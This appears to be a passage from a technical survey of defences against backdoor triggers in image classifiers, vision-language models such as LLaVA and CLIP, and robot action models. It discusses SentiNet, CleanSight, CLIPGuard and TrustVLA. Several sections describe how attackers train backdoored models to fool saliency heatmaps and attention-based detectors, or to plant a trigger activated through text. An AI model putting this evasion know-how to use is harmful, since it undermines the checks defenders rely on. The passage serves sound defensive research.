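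The starting models and the effort also differ. Noppel and colleagues began with an accurate classifier and used its heatmaps as the training target. For each attack, they searched a range of training settings and kept the best. A defender who attacks their own system has less reason to keep searching, and a failed attack shows only that this attempt didn't work.

### Checking several saliency methods

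A disguise made for one saliency method often fails on another. Noppel and colleagues measured this with the simplest version of their attack, where the trigger makes the heatmap show a square and doesn't change the prediction. The table gives the difference between the heatmap and that square on the scale above, so low values mean the attacker succeeded.

| Attacker trained against | Defender uses plain gradients | Defender uses Grad-CAM | Defender uses propagation |
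|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Propagation | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |
| All three | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Grad-CAM and propagation share much of their calculation, so an attack on one partly carries over to the other. Plain gradients are more useful as a second check. SentiNet could easily use masks from several methods because it already tests three masks per image, but each extra mask adds classifications and another chance of a false alarm. Februus would have to cut out every region that any method marks, which would damage more clean images.

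An attacker can respond by training against all three methods, as in the last row. When Noppel and colleagues did this with full disguise, every attack still worked, and the Grad-CAM heatmap differed from the original by only 0.073. The clean accuracies in that test probably come from a small sample, since they are all whole percentages and, for full disguise, exceed the original model's 91.9%.

Noppel and colleagues argue that the attacker can't know which saliency methods the defender uses, and that training against all of them would probably take too much computation. This protects a defender who keeps the choice secret, but the published versions of SentiNet and Februus both use Grad-CAM, so an attacker can guess that method.

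### Noise, smoothing and traces in the weights

Noppel and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each incoming image to disrupt the trigger. Clean accuracy began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but attack success did not begin to fall until 2.5, so noise strong enough to stop the attack would also ruin the classifier.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of the image, did slightly better at first, moving the heatmaps a little away from the attacker's pattern. It takes about 50 times as much computation. When Noppel and colleagues included SmoothGrad in the attacker's training, the attack recovered its full effect, though clean accuracy fell to about 89–90%.

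In the preprint, Noppel and colleagues mention a possible trace of the attack, because hiding the trigger changed the model's weights more than planting an ordinary backdoor did. But they measured the change by comparing each model with the clean one they had started from, which a customer who has only the finished model can't do. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against these backdoors that draws on batch normalisation.

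### Locating the trigger without the model's gradients

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) shows that an attacker who manipulates the model can also mislead explanation methods that use only its outputs. LIME, one such method, relies on masked images that look unnatural, so a model could learn to recognise them and behave differently. Replacing Grad-CAM with LIME would therefore not guarantee that the saliency map shows the trigger.

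Black-box defences that check whether the label changes when a region is covered are harder to fool. As in PatchCleanser's proof, a mask over the whole sticker hides the trigger from the model. The attacker could then keep the label at "speed limit" only by making the model give that label to masked clean stop signs too, which the defender can check. This test also doesn't rely on a heatmap to show which parts of the image led to the label.

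By the same reasoning, defenders who use Grad-CAM can run a quick consistency check by keeping the marked region, hiding everything else and classifying the result. For the disguised dog, the region over the head contains no white square, so the model should no longer classify the image as "automobile". Some clean images would also fail this check, because a model often needs more of the picture than the marked region. Noppel and colleagues didn't test the check, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

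The defender could also find candidate regions with a network that the attacker never touched, such as the general segmentation model in TRIM. A clean classifier wouldn't help, because it doesn't react to the sticker and so there is no reason for its heatmap to mark the sticker.

Tramèr and colleagues' finding about neural segmenters also matters here. A backdoor attacker can train the classifier to respond to any pattern, so he could first compute one that a public segmenter fails to outline and use it as the trigger, with no loss of effect on the classifier.

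## Does locating and removing triggers work for vision-language and robot models?

Region defences have stopped most attacks with small visible triggers on vision-language and robot models, but they need a new way to tell which region matters. An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list, so a defender can hide a region and see whether the label changes. A vision-language model instead writes an answer to a question about an image, and a vision-language-action model uses camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", to output movements of a robot arm.

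### What changes without a class label

Grad-CAM starts from the score of a single class, but a written answer has no such score because the model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with its own probabilities. Checking whether repainting changes the output is also less informative, since harmless repainting can turn "a dog on grass" into "a dog in a field".

In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Sun and colleagues' masked autoencoder method on a vision-language model. They could use only the half of the method's score that compares pixels, because the other half counts label changes. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the method lowered attack success for a patch trigger only from 100% to 88.3%, and the score for answers about clean images fell from 62.9 to 29.3.

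A robot task takes hundreds of control steps, each with new camera images, so small errors accumulate. A mistaken repair can also remove something the task needs. A classifier might still recognise a bus after a defence has painted over a wheel, but a robot can't pick up a bowl that the defence has painted out.

An attacker doesn't need one particular wrong movement either, because many different movements make the task fail. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, therefore define attack success as the share of normal performance that the trigger destroys:

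attack success = (success without trigger − success with trigger) / success without trigger

If a robot completes 99.0% of tasks without the trigger and 90.6% with it, attack success is 8.4/99.0, or about 8.5%.

### Regions that move a CLIP embedding

CLIP, the model trained on pairs of images and text, turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify a photograph, it picks the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a dog", has the embedding most similar to the photograph's. A backdoor moves the embedding of every triggered image towards that of the attacker's caption.

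In *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) extend the approach of TRIM, their region-by-region test for classifiers. Their system, CLIPGuard, needs access to CLIP's embeddings but not its weights or gradients.

1. Divide the image into a grid, mask one cell at a time and measure how far the embedding moves.
2. Run the Segment Anything Model only in the cells that move it most.
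3. Repaint each segment in turn and compute α · Δe + β · ΔSim. Here Δe is the distance the embedding moves, ΔSim is the average fall in similarity to the captions that matched best before, and α and β are weights.
4. Repaint all segments that score above a threshold and classify the result.

The table gives averages in per cent over four attacks (patch, blended, physical and label-consistent).

| Dataset | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
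|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ten classes of photographs | 98.4 | 3.2 | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 98.1 | 4.2 | 58.3 | 54.7 |

The undefended accuracy of 58.3% is oddly low for ten easy classes; the classifier in TRIM's tests reached about 82% on a similar set. The six-point loss on STL-10 matches TRIM's loss on CIFAR-10. Both probably occur because repainting the main object in a clean photograph also changes its embedding.

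The method also works on printed words, which can mislead CLIP without any backdoor. It reduced that attack's success rate on STL-10 from 95.3% to 5.0%.

Searching the grid first saves time. With an 8 by 8 grid, the defence took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10, compared with 2.98 seconds when it segmented the whole image. On the larger ImageNet images, it took 0.95 seconds instead of 8.04.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy claim that CLIPGuard outperforms existing black-box defences such as CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP. But in describing their experiments, they list CleanCLIP as needing the model's weights and training data, and CleanerCLIP as needing its internal activations. Their result tables include no black-box defence besides CLIPGuard, and they don't test it against an attacker who knows about it.

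### Following attention in language models

A vision-language model such as LLaVA converts an image into tokens (576 in version 1.5) and processes them together with the question's tokens. Its attention weights show how strongly each new word of the answer draws on each image token. Attention maps located triggers better than Grad-CAM in Subramanya and colleagues' tests of vision-transformer classifiers, so they are an obvious substitute for it in vision-language models.

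Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned LLaVA on poisoned data and found that the first answer token's attention concentrates on the trigger. They measure this concentration with entropy, as Jedi does for pixel values, but compute it over the shares of attention on the image tokens, using natural logarithms. Attention spread evenly over 576 tokens has an entropy of 6.36, compared with 2.20 for attention spread evenly over the nine tokens around a sticker. Their method fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, discards the training examples with unusually low entropy, and fine-tunes again on the rest.

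On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, this filter found 94.7% of the poisoned examples and cut attack success from 97.3% to 0.05%. When the attacker put several triggers in each image, the filter found 88.6% of the poisoned examples and discarded more clean ones, but only 1.2% of attacks still worked. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, but it can't protect someone who receives a finished model.

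CleanSight, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, uses attention to detect and remove triggers at inference time. On clean inputs, the middle layers of these models attend much more to the question than to the image, and a trigger reverses this. CleanSight computes the ratio of image attention to question attention for every attention head in three middle layers. It flags an input if these ratios are farther from the clean average than those of 99% of the inputs in a small clean set. For flagged inputs, it makes the later layers ignore every image token that receives more than a set amount of attention from any head, without repainting any pixels.

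The table gives attack success on VQAv2 in per cent. The ZIP defence transforms the whole image and then restores it with a diffusion model.

| Trigger | Undefended | Masked autoencoder | ZIP | CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 0.0 |
| Blended picture | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| Invisible, sample-specific | 98.8 | 100.0 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Warping | 100.0 | 99.2 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

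CleanSight stops the last three triggers, which defeat methods that cut out a region, because the tokens it removes don't have to be connected. It may remove far more than the trigger, because the cut-off in the main tests is 0.0001, while attention spread evenly over 576 tokens would give each about 0.0017. Removing ordinary tokens does some harm, since applying the same pruning to every input without the detector lowered the clean score on the patch model from 62.6 to 52.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the harm is small because the earlier layers have already absorbed the tokens' content by this stage.

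Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade the detector, with penalties that kept the attention ratios near clean levels or spread attention evenly over the image. At most 7.4% of these attacks survived. They conclude that fully hiding the shift in attention destroys the backdoor. Doan and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about heatmaps from a failed attack, but Noppel and colleagues later trained models that did hide the trigger. The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' tests could change only the small add-on parts that customers usually fine-tune, so an attacker who trains the whole model might do better.

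Removing too many image tokens can cause the behaviour the attacker wants. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests token masking on a model that fills in its answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Masking the 45% of image tokens with the highest saliency kept about 89% to 91% of normal performance. When the attacker wanted the model to refuse to answer, masking around 75% slightly raised attack success, because a model that can hardly see the image may refuse anyway.

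*Under the Skin* (2026) proposes that in models that process image and text tokens together, a backdoor responds to the meaning of a token's internal representation, not to the token's position or whether it came from the image. If that is right, an attacker could plant a backdoor with images and activate it with text, leaving no image region to remove.

### How TrustVLA finds a trigger in a robot's view

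Fu and colleagues assume that the robot's owner runs the model herself, can read its internal values and can record a few clean episodes, but has no examples of the trigger. Their defence, TrustVLA, checks each camera observation before the robot chooses its next action.

**Detection.** The model's output layer normally scores the possible output tokens from the last hidden layer. TrustVLA applies it to every layer and every input token, which gives an amount of evidence for each of the V possible outputs. If the total evidence at a token is E, its uncertainty is

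EU = V / (E + 2V)

Fu and colleagues suggest that a trigger multiplies the evidence across the whole image, which makes the uncertainty nearly uniform. Suppose V = 4 and two image tokens have evidence of 4 and 12. Their uncertainties are 4/12 = 0.33 and 4/20 = 0.20. If a trigger multiplies both evidence values by ten, the uncertainties become 4/48 = 0.08 and 4/128 = 0.03, so the gap shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05. TrustVLA combines low uncertainty, high evidence and unusual variation in the first layer into one score, R, and raises an alarm if R exceeds a threshold τ set on clean episodes.

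TrustVLA divides the attention each image token receives in the late layers by the token's average attention over all layers. A bowl that receives similar attention throughout has a ratio near 1, while a sticker that receives more attention in the late layers has a higher ratio. TrustVLA then builds compact candidate regions around the eight tokens with the highest ratios. Each region can cover at most 16 of the 256 image tokens, about 6% of the picture.

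**Score drop.** It masks each region S temporarily and computes R again. The drop is

Δ(S) = R(image) − R(image with S masked)

TrustVLA rejects a region if the score stays above τ after masking. NEO and TRIM use a similar cover test that checks the label instead of an internal score. Masking a region that passes lowers the score to τ or below, but this doesn't prove that the region is the trigger.

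In the elbow step, TrustVLA compares each remaining region's drop with its area. In this invented example, R is 20 before masking and τ is 5.

| Region masked | Tokens | R after masking | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sticker | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Whole sticker | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Sticker and part of the bowl | 9 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Bowl | 6 | 19 | 1 |

Neither the bowl nor half the sticker meets the threshold. Expanding from the whole four-token sticker to the nine-token region increases the drop by only half a point, so the curve of drop against area bends at four tokens, and TrustVLA selects the sticker. It then adds neighbouring regions that produce a similar drop.

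TrustVLA repaints the chosen region and passes the repaired image to the robot's model. If no region brings the score below τ, it reports a fault instead of repainting.

Februus repaints every image, whereas TrustVLA changes an observation only when its detector flags a trigger. This difference matters for a robot that rarely or never encounters a trigger.

### Results on simulated tasks

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, using the robot model OpenVLA, which the BadVLA attack had poisoned during fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of 500 episodes in which the robot completed its task. The oracle in the last column is given the trigger's location and repaints exactly that area.

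| Task set | No trigger, undefended | Trigger, undefended | Trigger, TrustVLA | Trigger, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 97.6 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 | 97.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 91.6 |
| Average | 97.1 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 96.1 |

The robot still failed every triggered task when the images were compressed or had noise added. TrustVLA did slightly better against INFUSE, an attack that survives later fine-tuning on clean data, with success rates on triggered tasks between 86.6% and 97.4%.

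The detector caught 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA episodes and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean ones, whereas SentiNet rejected about one clean image in ten. In a smaller test on recorded internal values, the false-alarm rate fell from 17.2% with five clean calibration examples to 2.5% with 40.

### Attention alone

To see what each step contributes, Fu and colleagues removed parts of the search and measured success on 200 triggered episodes per task set.

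| Way of choosing the region | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 81.0 | 86.0 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 74.0 |
| Largest score drop | 98.0 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 48.0 | 81.0 |
| Elbow | 98.0 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 51.0 | 79.8 |
| Elbow plus neighbouring regions | 98.0 | 98.0 | 74.0 | 83.5 | 88.4 |

Attention alone is the weakest method on average, presumably because it also marks objects that the robot needs. The score drop fixes most of this problem on the first three task sets but does worse than attention on LIBERO-10, where scenes are the most cluttered. The elbow is no better on average than taking the largest drop. Most of the remaining gain comes from adding neighbouring regions, although that step lowers success on Goal from 84.5% to 74.0%.

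The 74.0% on Goal is also far below the 88.6% in the main test. With 200 episodes, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two set-ups probably differ in a way that affects the result. Fu and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

These results are a reason for caution about designs that rely more heavily on attention. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such defence for robots, which finds tokens with abnormal attention, masks the region and reconstructs the image. It also uses cues from deep layers to locate the trigger, so the attention-only row isn't a test of it.

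### What the oracle comparison shows

The oracle restores success to 96.1% on average, one point below the undefended robot's rate without a trigger, so repainting does little damage when the mask is right. TrustVLA is 5.9 points behind the oracle, mostly because it chooses the wrong region or only part of the right one. On Object and LIBERO-10, the detector caught every triggered episode, so missed detections can't explain the gap there. On Goal, it missed 11 of 500, which accounts for at most about a quarter of the 8.4-point gap.

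A better search for the trigger won't help in episodes where even the oracle fails. On LIBERO-10 the oracle failed in 42 of 500 episodes, but the undefended robot failed in 30 of 500 with no trigger, so most of the oracle's failures are probably unrelated to the attack. In the others, the trigger may have covered something the robot needed, or repainting may have disturbed it. The options in those cases are a better repair method, a second camera angle or stopping the robot. The oracle's success rate is an upper limit only for this repainting method.

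In a separate check of 50 triggered LIBERO-10 episodes, all five failures came from two tasks: placing a mug and a pudding near a plate, and putting a book into a compartment of a caddy. Both tasks require the area around the trigger to stay intact.

### Other robots, delay and adaptive attackers

Fu and colleagues also applied TrustVLA, with little tuning, to π0.5, a robot model that produces actions differently. BadVLA's attack success rate fell from almost 100% to between 0.4% and 11.8% on three of the task sets, and to 24.1% on LIBERO-10.

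They then ran the backdoored π0.5 on a real arm with two cameras, using a purple wooden block as the trigger. Each cell shows the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl | 26 | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Place and stack blocks | 30 | 28 | 1 | 24 |

The defence recovered most of the performance lost to the trigger. However, the backdoor had already reduced performance on the strawberry task, so an owner who tested the model first might have rejected it.

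On clean episodes, the detector added 6 to 21 milliseconds per action to the roughly 105 to 115 milliseconds the robot's model already took. On triggered episodes, the average added time rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds, although the detector searched for a trigger region on only 2.7% to 7.5% of actions. Dividing the increase by that share gives roughly 0.35 to 0.4 seconds per search. A slow arm can probably tolerate such a pause, but a fast-moving robot may not.

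TrustVLA can remove only compact visual triggers. With it in place, attacks succeeded 0% to 9% of the time when Fu and colleagues changed the trigger's appearance, size and position. They expect TrustVLA to raise an alarm and stop the robot if the trigger is a filter over the whole image or part of an object the task needs, but they don't report how often it would do so.

Fu and colleagues ran a small test of adaptive attackers. They added a training penalty that pulls the internal measurements of triggered inputs towards clean values, and ran 50 episodes at each of two penalty strengths, on the Spatial tasks only. TrustVLA detected every triggered episode, and attack success after the defence was 6.3% and 0.0%. The penalty did not target the search for regions, and they make no claim about attackers who evade both the detector and the search.
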